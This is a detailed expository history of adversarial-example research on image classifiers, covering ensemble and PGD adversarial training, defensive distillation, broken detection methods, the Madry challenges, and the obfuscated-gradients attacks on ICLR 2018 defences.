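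Many of the top defences included the published networks. The runner-up randomly resized and padded each image, passed it to the Inception-ResNet v2, and averaged 30 such predictions to score 92.4%. The winner scored 95.3% by training a second network to remove the perturbation. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) lists the winner's four classifiers, two of which were ensemble-trained.

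Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that defences built on ensemble training did better against the single most effective attack. The best of them, which randomly perturbed images before passing them to the published network, was at least 53.6% accurate against every attack, while the winner's accuracy fell to 11.8% against one. This comparison is weak evidence for ensemble training, because the winner also used ensemble-trained networks and the published network's accuracy fell to 1.9% without the random perturbation.

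### The white-box objection and the reply

Mądry and colleagues objected that the method is not an effective defence in a white-box setting, because PGD can reliably find adversarial examples for such networks. They gave no figures, but Tramèr and colleagues reported that their own ensemble-trained networks did about as badly as the one-step-trained Inception v3 under white-box multi-step attacks and under a random step followed by a gradient step. Access to the target network made a large difference in a competitor's experiment included in the competition report. Examples built on seven ordinary networks fooled the published Inception-ResNet v2 on 23.8% of images, while examples built on four adversarially trained networks, including the target itself, fooled it on 94.4%.

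Tramèr and colleagues replied that the method was meant for transfer attacks. They agreed that white-box security is the stronger and ideal goal, but considered security against attackers without the parameters reasonable for deployed systems and "more tractable". Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) left the method out of their tests of white-box defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* because it was meant for transfer attacks.

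Tramèr et al. also doubted that white-box success on MNIST would carry over to harder datasets. Over 80% of the pixels in an average MNIST image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If a program rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification, a perturbation of at most 0.3 can change only about 6% of the rounded pixels, which is not true of photographs. An ordinary network with this rounding step and no adversarial training had an error of at most 11.4% under a white-box multi-step attack, close to the 10.7% error of Mądry et al.'s network under their most effective attack.

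The 2017 figures overstated robustness even to transfer attacks. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both of the competition's attack tracks, built his adversarial examples on a group of networks that excluded two ensemble-trained Inception v3 models. According to the competition report, his attack fooled those two models on 62.8% and 58.1% of images at ε = 16, whereas the most effective transfer attack in the original tests had left them with an error of about 34%. Unlike the original sources, his group included another ensemble-trained network. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced a transfer attack that cut the ImageNet accuracy of ensemble adversarial training from 66.6% to 47.1%. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports an average success rate of 73.0% against the top competition defences and the official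 baselines, compared with 66.4% for the competition's winning attack.

Tramèr and colleagues left attacks that query the network for future work. *GenAttack* (2018) describes one that needs only the network's output probabilities. It keeps a small population of altered images, favours those that come closest to a chosen wrong label, and combines and randomly changes them until one succeeds. With a budget of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about 13 on the 0 to 255 scale, it made an ensemble-trained Inception v3 give the chosen label for 95 of 100 test images. The median number of queries was 21,966, about twice as many as for an ordinary Inception v3.

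## The 2017 saddle-point formulation and training against projected gradient descent

Tramèr and colleagues kept the one-step attack and generated some of their training examples using other networks. In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues at MIT instead trained each network on examples from a multi-step attack using its own gradients, aiming for robustness against an adversary who knows all its parameters. They derived this training method from a definition of what a robust classifier should do.

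### Choosing the allowed perturbations first

Most researchers who proposed defences at the time designed a mechanism and then tested it against known attacks. Mądry and colleagues objected that such tests never establish which class of attacks the mechanism rules out, and noted that stronger attacks had defeated most of the proposals. In *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, a talk about the work, Mądry asked researchers to state precisely what a model should withstand and what it may remain vulnerable to, and then to design the defence to provide that guarantee.

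The first step is therefore to fix a set S of perturbations that the adversary may add to an image. In the experiments, S is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. Mądry and colleagues chose it as a stand-in for images that look alike to people, and called better measures of similarity an important direction for research. They then changed the definition of risk to include the adversary:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E₍x,y₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

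E is the average over the distribution of images and labels. ρ averages the highest loss the adversary can cause on each image, whereas ordinary risk averages the loss on the unmodified images. The 2015 objectives summed this highest loss over a training set. Averaging it over the whole distribution makes robustness on unseen images the stated goal, although Mądry and colleagues also had to train on a finite set.

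The formula describes both attacks and defences. Attacking a network with fixed parameters means trying to find the worst δ, which is the inner maximization. FGSM approximates the solution in one step, and the basic iterative method uses several. Adversarial training is the outer minimization, and its variants differ mainly in how well they solve the inner problem. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change, such as L-BFGS, fit this description less exactly.

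The saddle-point formulation also separates adversarial training from ordinary data augmentation. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out in their lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, that augmentation with random changes replaces the maximum with an average. Suppose an image has one pixel, ε is 1, and changing the pixel by δ raises the loss by δ² + 0.1δ. A uniformly random change between −1 and 1, as in augmentation, raises the loss by 0.33 on average, while the worst change, δ = 1, which adversarial training looks for, raises it by 1.1.

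The notes also argue that adversarial examples should not be surprising. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on images from the data distribution, without accounting for an adversary. A network can therefore do very well on this objective and still fail on inputs that almost never occur by chance.

### What a small value of the objective would guarantee

If the highest loss over S is small, no allowed perturbation makes the network mislabel the image, which is the guarantee Huang and colleagues had wanted. With cross-entropy, "small" means below ln 2, or about 0.69. A network that mislabels an image gives some wrong label at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct label has a probability of at most one half and the loss is at least ln 2. If ρ, the average worst-case loss, is 0.07, the adversary can cause a mistake on at most about 10% of images, because more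 failures would push the average above 0.07. A loss above 0.69 doesn't always mean a mistake. With ten labels, a network can give the correct one a probability of 0.4 and still rank it first, although the loss is 0.92.

The guarantee requires the true maximum, but an attack may find a point with lower loss. Any value of ρ computed with an attack is therefore a lower bound, up to the error from using a finite number of images. A large value proves that the network is not robust, but a small one proves robustness only if the attack came close to the true maximum. This is why Mądry and colleagues put so much effort into the inner problem. Mądry described the connection between attack and defense as a duality: "If you can reliably attack it, you can also reliably defend".

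### Why "saddle point" is a loose name

In optimization, a saddle point of a loss that depends on θ and δ is a pair of values at which the trainer can't lower the loss by changing θ alone and the adversary can't raise it by changing δ alone. Classical theorems guarantee that such a pair exists when the loss is convex in θ and concave in δ and both variables range over suitable sets. In that case, it doesn't matter whether the trainer or the adversary moves first.

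Neither condition holds for a neural network. Even for logistic regression, the loss is convex in the perturbation δ, while the theorems require it to be concave. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their problem is neither convex nor concave, but used both "saddle point" and "min-max" for the same formula.

A saddle point does not always exist. Suppose the trainer picks θ and the adversary picks δ, both between −1 and 1, and the loss is (θ − δ)². If the adversary commits first, the trainer sets θ = δ and the loss is 0. If the trainer commits first, its best choice is θ = 0, and the adversary then picks 1 or −1 for a loss of 1. These values differ, so there is no saddle point. If the two sides took turns making their best replies, they would cycle forever, with the trainer moving to 1, the adversary to −1, the trainer to −1, the adversary to 1, and so on.

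In the 2017 min-max problem, the trainer chooses θ first, and the adversary sees it before choosing δ, as in an attack on a finished network. Training with small steps can also work in the example. At θ = 0.5 the worst δ is −1, and a step that lowers the loss at that δ moves θ towards 0. Once θ is near 0, the worst δ keeps changing sign, but small steps keep θ close to the best value.

### The training algorithm

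Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) as the attack. The name refers to descent on the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss. One update of the network works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move every pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point, and move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry.
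3. Project the result back into the allowed set by clipping every pixel to within ε of its original value. Repeat the last two operations a fixed number of times.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the final perturbed images, using the correct labels, and take an ordinary training step.

The second and third operations together are the basic iterative method, started here from a random point. In the fourth operation, the training step treats the perturbed images as fixed inputs. The rule for differentiating a maximum justifies this when the attack has found the worst case. Huang and colleagues had already proved their own form of this rule.

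Each step uses only the sign of the gradient, as in FGSM. Mądry and colleagues chose this because it makes the step size easier to set. Gradients vary greatly in length from one image to another, so a step proportional to the gradient could leave some images almost unchanged and move others all the way to the edge of the ball.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8 and seven steps of 2. These steps cover a distance of 14, but the allowed range is 16 wide. A pixel with the value 120 that starts at 112, the bottom of its range, can reach at most 126. Their 20-step test attack covers 40, enough to cross the range twice, so it can reach points that the training attack could not reach from the same start. On MNIST, they trained with ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, a total distance of 0.4. This is enough for a black pixel, which can only rise from 0 to 0.3, but not for every mid-grey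 pixel, whose range is 0.6 wide.

The random start makes the attack different each time the network sees the same image. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running the attack from several starts for each batch, since training passes over the data many times and each pass uses a new start.

The loss on the perturbed training images fell steadily over about 100,000 updates on MNIST and 75,000 on CIFAR-10. Madry et al. took this as a sign that they were solving the saddle-point problem. This is weak evidence on its own, because gradient masking can also lower the training loss.

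### The landscape of the inner problem

Huang, Shaham, Lyu and their colleagues had all considered the inner maximization too hard for deep networks. A multi-step attack finds a local maximum of the loss, and a ball in hundreds of dimensions may contain a huge number of local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the loss differs among them.

Madry et al. ran PGD on five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. For each image, they started from 100,000 random points in the ball around it and ran PGD until the loss stopped rising. The loss rose similarly in every run and levelled off after a few steps. The final values for each image fell into a narrow range with no outliers, and they were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

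The runs did not all reach the same point. Mądry and colleagues measured the distance and angle between every pair of maxima. The distances were close to those between random points in the ball, and the angles were close to 90 degrees. For MNIST, two random points in a ball of radius 0.3 are about 6.9 apart in Euclidean distance, ignoring the limits on pixel values, and the ball's longest diagonal is 16.8. Along the line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

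The one-pixel loss δ² + 0.1δ behaves similarly. An attack that starts above −0.05 climbs to δ = 1, where the loss is 1.1, and one that starts below −0.05 climbs to δ = −1, where the loss is 0.9. The two maxima are as far apart as the ball allows but have similar values. An attack that reaches the lower one still gives training a useful example, although training only on that side would leave the other unprotected. A random start leads to the lower maximum 47.5% of the time, so the probability that five random starts all miss the higher one is about 2%.

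Some of the perturbations they found pointed against the gradient at the clean image. FGSM cannot produce such perturbations because it only moves pixels in the direction that gradient indicates. One-step attacks therefore search only a small part of the set of harmful perturbations.

For a single image, 100,000 runs without an outlier make it unlikely that more than about 3 random starts in 100,000 lead to a much higher maximum. But the runs don't rule out higher maxima that PGD doesn't reach from a random start, and they covered only ten images. The paper's accuracy figures also show that small differences in loss between maxima matter. On MNIST, running the 40-step attack from 20 starts instead of one lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so the extra starts found mistakes on about 280 of the 10,000 test digits that the single run had missed.

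### The first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this experiment that a first-order adversary, one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, "will not find significantly better local maxima than PGD". If this is true, a network that withstands PGD also withstands every other attack that relies on gradients. They said that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist, but argued that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

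Mądry and colleagues compared restricting the adversary to first-order attacks with a restriction that cryptographers use. Most encryption schemes can't resist an attacker with unlimited time, who could try every key. Cryptographers instead promise security against an attacker whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the key, which excludes trying every key because that takes exponential time. Mądry and colleagues limited the information the adversary uses instead of its computing time, because researchers did not yet understand how computationally hard many machine-learning problems are. They thought first-order attacks were the natural class because practitioners solve most optimization problems in machine learning, including training deep networks, with first-order methods.

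The analogy shows why a guarantee against a limited adversary can be worth having, but the limit to first-order attacks is narrower. Polynomial time is meant to include any attack that is feasible on long keys, whatever its method. An attacker who faces an image classifier can use methods other than gradients, and some of these may need little computation. The conjecture also rests on the landscape experiment and the tests of trained networks, rather than on a hardness assumption that specialists have tried for decades to refute. Mądry acknowledged that he and his colleagues had checked the reliability of their attacks only from the first-order perspective, and that much better maxima might exist beyond the reach of first-order methods.

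They also expected the guarantee to be stronger against attackers without access to the network, because those attackers have less information than a gradient provides. This follows only if the gradient is informative. Tramèr and colleagues had found that the Inception v3 trained on one-step examples misclassified adversarial examples from another network more often than one-step examples made with its own gradients.

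### Results on MNIST

An ordinary convolutional network classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly but only 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3. After training against PGD, its clean accuracy was 98.8%. The table gives its accuracy under attacks that use gradients from the network itself, from a copy trained in the same way with a different random initialization, or from a different convolutional architecture.

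| Attack | Starts | Own gradients | Trained copy | Other architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% | 96.8% | 95.4% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% | not reported | not reported |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% | not reported | not reported |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% | 95.7% | not reported |
| Targeted, 40 steps | 1 | 92.7% | not reported | not reported |
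| Score difference, 40 steps | 1 | 94.0% | 97.0% | not reported |
| Score difference, high confidence | 1 | 93.9% | 96.4% | 95.7% |

The score-difference attacks use a loss from Carlini and Wagner that compares the network's score for the correct label with its highest score for a wrong label, before the last layer turns the scores into probabilities. The high-confidence version continues until the wrong label's score is far above the correct label's. Mądry and colleagues optimized both versions with PGD, so these rows test a different loss with the same search method.

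The most effective attack, the longest PGD run with the most starts, reduced accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy under FGSM was 95.6%, so a one-step test would have overstated robustness by 6.3 percentage points relative to this attack. That gap is small compared with the collapse in accuracy when networks trained on one-step examples were attacked with PGD.

Accuracy held at every budget up to the 0.3 used in training, then dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets. Mądry and colleagues also tested the network on perturbations limited by Euclidean (ℓ2) length, which it had not seen in training. They reported quite good accuracy even at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, where the changes were large enough to confuse a person. They used only PGD for these ℓ2 tests.

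The result is partly due to MNIST itself. In an appendix to the published paper, Mądry and colleagues reported that the network's first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter, followed by a rectified linear unit, acts as a threshold on one pixel. If the threshold is 0.35, for example, a black pixel that the adversary has raised by 0.3 still gives an output of 0, so the perturbation has no effect. The network had learned something close to the rounding that Tramèr and colleagues applied by hand, which works because most MNIST pixels are black or white.

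### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a residual network, whose layers add corrections to their input, ten times wider than the standard version. With ordinary training, it classified 95.2% of clean images correctly and 3.5% under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8. Training against seven-step PGD reduced clean accuracy to 87.3% and raised accuracy under the 20-step attack to 45.8%. The table gives the PGD-trained network's results under attacks from three sources.

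| Attack | Own gradients | PGD-trained copy | Ordinarily trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Score difference, 30 steps | 46.8% | 78.7% | not reported |

Mądry and colleagues called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". The 20-step attack caused mistakes on 54.2% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and each mistake has a loss of at least 0.69, so the average worst-case loss was at least 0.38. For MNIST, the same calculation gives at least 0.07. On CIFAR-10, the objective had clearly not reached a value small enough to guarantee robustness, regardless of how strong the attack was.

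Tramèr and colleagues had found gradient masking in their one-step-trained networks, where a small random step before the gradient step made the attack much stronger. On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the random step made the attack weaker, leaving 60.3% accuracy compared with 56.1% for plain FGSM, so the gradients at the clean images were not misleading in the way they had been after one-step training. On the ordinary network, the random step strengthened the attack, reducing accuracy from 32.7% to 25.1%.

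### Transfer between networks

The last column of the CIFAR-10 table shows how much the result of a transfer test depends on the source network. Examples that reduced an ordinary copy's accuracy to 0.0% left the PGD-trained network at 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean images, so testing only with these would have made it look almost immune. Examples from another PGD-trained network of the same width reduced its accuracy to 64.2%, and those from the next most effective source, the narrower PGD-trained network, reduced it to 72.1%. Networks trained on FGSM examples were no better as sources than ordinary ones.

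Adversarial examples transferred just as poorly in the opposite direction. The ordinary wide network correctly classified 79.7% of the seven-step examples built on the PGD-trained network, but none of those built on another ordinary copy. The two kinds of training therefore seem to leave networks with different weaknesses.

Mądry and colleagues concluded that training against a stronger attack reduces transfer, and reported that larger networks do too. For most of these tests they used copies with the same architecture, because they thought these were probably the worst case. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the transfer attacks they tried did less damage than the strongest attacks on the network's own gradients, as one would expect if those gradients are useful to an attacker.

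### What changed between versions of the paper

The main MNIST and CIFAR-10 results, including the headline figures of 89.3% and 45.8%, are the same in the 2017 preprint and in the version that Mądry and colleagues published at ICLR in 2018. Their claims about these results did change.

In the abstract of the preprint, Mądry and colleagues wrote of a guarantee that would protect against "any adversary". In the conference version, they changed this to "a well-defined class of adversaries", which is more accurate because the objective covers only perturbations in S and the experiments covered only first-order attacks. For CIFAR-10, they recommended training larger networks in the preprint, but in the conference version they instead expected progress from understanding how adversarial training works and finding techniques to complement it. They also moved the landscape study from the main text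 to an appendix.

### What was inherited and what was new

Most of the parts already existed: the worst-case objective and the rule for its gradient, the multi-step attack with clipping, and the random step before a gradient step. In his talk, Mądry credited Huang et al. and Shaham et al.

Successful training against a multi-step attack was new. The study of the loss landscape was also new, and it answered the objection that the inner problem is intractable, at least for the images and networks studied. Mądry and colleagues also made network size part of the method and tested with many more attacks than earlier work on adversarial training, including long runs with repeated starts.

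The 2017 paper probably persuaded readers because of its testing, though this is a judgement about readers that the paper's experiments can't settle. Its objective had already appeared in the 2015 papers, which had not persuaded them. The landscape study covered ten images and left room for higher maxima. Larger networks were not enough either, since the wide CIFAR-10 network had 0% accuracy under PGD after training on FGSM examples. The multi-step solver did produce the robustness, but a reader who knew of the failure on ImageNet had reason to doubt it. It was harder to dismiss a network that kept 89.3% accuracy on MNIST after 20 runs of a 100-step attack with full access to its parameters, particularly when Mądry and colleagues had published challenges inviting others to break their networks.

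## How should a defence be tested? Broken defences and the rules that followed

Mądry and colleagues had objected to the common practice of testing a new defence only against known attacks. An attacker can study a deployed classifier's defence and design a new attack with a different loss function, step size or starting point.

Between 2016 and 2018, Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner, Anish Athalye and a few others built an attack for each of a number of published defences and found that most of the reported robustness disappeared. They argued that a defence should resist the best attack anyone can design within a stated threat model, not only the attacks that already exist. This standard is much harder to meet because nobody can list every possible attack.

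### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted distillation, a method for compressing large networks. Distillation trains a second network to reproduce the probabilities that a first network gives to every label. These probabilities carry more information than the correct label alone. They might show, for example, that a particular 7 looks a little like a 1. Papernot and colleagues made the two networks the same size and aimed for a smoother network, whose output changes little when the image changes slightly.

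The method depends on a setting called the temperature, T. A network's last layer gives each label i a score zᵢ, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of label i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Ordinary networks use a temperature T of 1, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for the training images. It then trains a second network on those probabilities at the same temperature, and sets T back to 1 to classify new images.

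Papernot and colleagues tested defensive distillation with an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount to make the network output a label the attacker chose. Distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They found that it could shrink the gradients an attacker uses by a factor of 10³⁰, and gave this as the reason the defence worked.

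Carlini and Wagner showed in 2016 that the tiny gradients came from a change in the scale of the logits. Training at T = 100 divides every logit by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At test time T returns to 1, so these larger logits are no longer divided by 100.

Suppose an ordinary network gives two labels the logits 5 and 0. The less likely label has a probability of 0.7%. If distillation raises the logits to 500 and 0, that probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive value a 32-bit number can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to 0. The slope of the probability is just as small and also rounds to 0, so an attack that follows the slope never leaves the clean image. The adversarial examples still exist, so this is gradient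 masking caused by rounding.

Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax restores the gradient and lets the L-BFGS attack work again. The same change did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### An attack on the logits

Carlini and Wagner designed new attacks for three norms. The ℓ2 version looks for a small change δ that makes the network choose a target label t:

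minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( highest logit of any other label − logit of t, −κ ).

The function f measures how far the target label's logit is behind the highest of the others. If the target's logit is 2 and the highest of the others is 5, f is 3, and it falls to 0 when the target catches up. With κ = 0, raising the target's logit further does not lower f. With κ = 20, the attack continues until the target leads by 20, which gives a high-confidence adversarial example. To keep each pixel between 0 and 1, the attack writes it as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for any w, and adjusts w.

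Here c multiplies f, so the best value is the smallest one that works, whereas in the L-BFGS attack c multiplied the distance and the best value was the largest. For the two-pixel image (0.5, 0.5) from the background section, c = 0.1 moves the image by 0.11 and the label stays A. With c = 0.2, the image moves 0.22, the shortest distance to the boundary. Any larger c gives the same solution, because f is flat once B's score reaches A's. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in B, which is why the earlier attack could overshoot to 0.32. On a real network, a large c still makes the first steps too greedy, so Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest workable value for each image.

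They compared seven choices of f on 1,000 MNIST attacks with randomly chosen target labels. Cross-entropy always succeeded but needed an average ℓ2 change of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the logit version. Three functions based on the output probabilities succeeded on only 44% to 55% of attempts. Probabilities hardly change near a clean image and change very quickly near the decision boundary. The average slope of the cross-entropy objective was about half a million times larger at the closest adversarial example than at the original image, so no single c suits the whole search.

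The new attacks succeeded every time on distilled networks under all three norms. The average ℓ2 change they needed was 2.2 on MNIST and 0.60 on CIFAR-10, up from 1.76 and 0.33 on undistilled networks. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. A change of 0.60 spread equally over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image would alter each by about 0.011, or roughly 3 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is very hard to see.

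The temperature experiment shows how badly a weak test can mislead. In the original work, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 to 100 cut the attack's success rate on MNIST from 91% to 24% to 0.5%, so the defence seemed to improve steadily as the temperature rose. Under the new ℓ2 attack, the temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

An attacker could also ignore the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner built adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and raised κ so that the network misclassified them with higher confidence. At κ = 40, nearly all of them also fooled the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner recommended testing every new defence with both a powerful attack on the defended model and high-confidence examples transferred from an undefended one.

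### Ten methods of detection

Some researchers responded to failed defences by trying to detect adversarial images and reject them, which seemed easier than classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten such methods from seven papers against an attacker who doesn't know the detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but has to train a copy on separate data. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against the attacker who didn't know the detector existed.

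One method added an eleventh label to the classifier and trained it to give that label to adversarial images. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner generated without accounting for the defence. When they attacked the eleven-label network directly, aiming for a wrong digit, they succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, the method failed even against examples generated without accounting for it, catching 70% of them but also rejecting 40% of clean images.

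Another method used a separate network as the detector, and a positive score marked an image as suspicious. Carlini and Wagner merged the two networks into one classifier with an extra label, whose logit was (detector score + 1) × the classifier's highest logit. If the highest logit is 8 and the detector score is 0.5, the extra label's logit is 12, so the system rejects the image. If the score is −0.25, the extra label's logit is 6, so the system accepts the image. An ordinary attack that makes the merged classifier output a wrong digit therefore fools both networks, and this attack succeeded every time.

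The most resistant method ran the classifier 30 times, switching off a random set of units each time, and rejected images on which the predictions varied. It detected 75% of the standard attack's examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. When the attack used the merged-classifier trick, the detector still caught 60% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the loss function, which measured variation using probabilities instead of logits, so again no single c worked. They then fixed several random choices of units in advance and minimized the average loss over those networks, which produced examples that fooled the defence 98% of the time.

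If they had stopped after their first attempt, they could have honestly reported that the detector mostly resisted an adaptive attack. A failed adaptive attack is therefore also weak evidence of robustness when its designer made only one attempt. They did find that this defence made attacks harder, and called it the only method of the ten that was "not completely broken". The required change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold, to 1.1, on CIFAR-10, though the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked unchanged.

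Defences that worked on MNIST often did not work as well on other data. A detector that rejected images unlike the training examples of their class nearly doubled the change needed to fool it on MNIST, to 3.81. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial example looked more typical of its new class than the original image did 80% of the time. Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to test on more than MNIST, to report how many clean images a detector rejects, and to publish their code. The designers of seven of the ten methods they tested had not released theirs, even when asked.

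### Two public challenges

Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their defence. For the *MNIST challenge* (2017), they published their training code and network architecture but kept the parameters secret. Anyone could submit altered versions of the 10,000 test digits, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. They also published a digital fingerprint of the parameter file so that people could later check that nobody had swapped the network. The *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) used the same format, with a limit of 8 per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale.

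While the models' parameters were secret, only transfer attacks were possible. The best of these reduced accuracy to 92.76% on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the organizers' own opening entry reduced accuracy the most, to 63.39%. Mądry and colleagues released the parameters in October and December 2017 and began to rank white-box attacks.

| Attack | Date of entry | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
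| FGSM | late 2017 | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| PGD, one start | late 2017 | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| PGD, 50 starts | November 2017 | 89.62% | not listed |
| PGD, 10 starts | August 2018 | not listed | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | August 2018 | 88.79% | 44.71% |
| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% | not listed |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% | not listed |

PGD took 100 steps on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. The released CIFAR-10 network had 47.04% accuracy under the 20-step attack, but Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% in their paper, so the figures probably come from different training runs.

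On MNIST, almost four years of submissions lowered the best white-box score by 1.62 points, or 162 digits. Running PGD from 50 starts instead of one had already lowered it by 2.90 points. On CIFAR-10, the re-scored accuracy of 44.71% is 2.33 points below the organizers' first white-box figure. By contrast, the first serious adaptive attack had almost completely defeated distillation and most of the detectors. The accuracy first reported for the adversarially trained networks under attack was slightly too high, but the claim that they are far more robust than ordinary networks held up.

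*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) introduced an attack called MultiTargeted, which runs a separate search for each wrong label, or nine searches with ten classes. Each search tries to raise that label's logit relative to the correct one. For the same number of gradient computations, ordinary PGD with more restarts tended to do better on MNIST, while MultiTargeted did better on CIFAR-10. A test that varies only the starting point or only the loss can therefore miss adversarial examples on one of these datasets.

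### The defences accepted at ICLR 2018

By the end of 2017, researchers had begun routinely testing defences against multi-step attacks, and several new defences appeared to pass. Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. The design of these defences deprived the attacker of useful gradients, whereas in earlier cases of masking, networks had usually learned to mislead the attack during training. Athalye and colleagues identified three kinds of obfuscated gradients.

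Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. A pixel at 0.52 becomes 0.5, as does every value near it, so its gradient is 0. Athalye and colleagues get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which uses the real rounding to compute the network's output but treats rounding as returning its input unchanged when computing the gradient. The attacker then gets the slope of the loss at 0.5. If that slope is positive and each step is 0.01, the pixel reaches 0.56 after four steps, the rounded value jumps to 0.6, and the loss rises.

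Stochastic gradients come from random choices at test time, so an attack computed for one choice may fail for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) instead follows the gradient of the average loss over many random choices, which it estimates by sampling.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long computation on the image before classification, often an optimization loop that replaces the image with a similar one. Reparameterization avoids the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. BPDA can also skip the loop.

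The table gives each defence's accuracy under the new attacks. The first seven rows show the defences without added adversarial training.

| Defence | Dataset | Gradient problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding of pixels | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Image transformations, such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | Shattered, some also random | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
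| Randomly switching off units | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Na and colleagues' adversarial training, ε = 0.015 | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |
| PGD adversarial training, ε = 0.031 | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |

Thermometer encoding shows how a defence can weaken adversarial training when the two are combined. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They wrote a multi-step attack for the encoded images, trained the network against it, and reported 80% accuracy at ε = 0.031. But their own transfer test had cut accuracy to 67%,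 and a transfer attack should not beat a good white-box attack. Because the network had been trained only against this weak attack, Athalye and colleagues were able to reduce its accuracy to 30% with BPDA, well below the 47% that PGD training kept without the encoding.

The runner-up in the 2017 competition had used random resizing and padding. Its designers' strongest attack, which used a small fixed set of random patterns, reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they called an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out with EOT, which reduced accuracy to 0% even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. The designers of the method that switches off random units had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at each of many steps broke it.

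Defense-GAN was the one defence that partly succeeded. It replaces each image with a similar one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defence would leave these examples unchanged and have 0% accuracy, but the real version searches imperfectly for the replacement, and its errors destroyed many of them. Athalye and colleagues' BPDA attack succeeded on 45% of the digits.

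The only two defences whose claims survived were both forms of adversarial training. PGD training kept over 70% accuracy at ε = 0.015, far more than the other. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in PGD training and noted that its evaluation by Mądry and colleagues already included all the checks they recommended. Athalye and colleagues did have reservations: adversarial training is difficult at ImageNet scale, and training in one norm gives limited protection in others.

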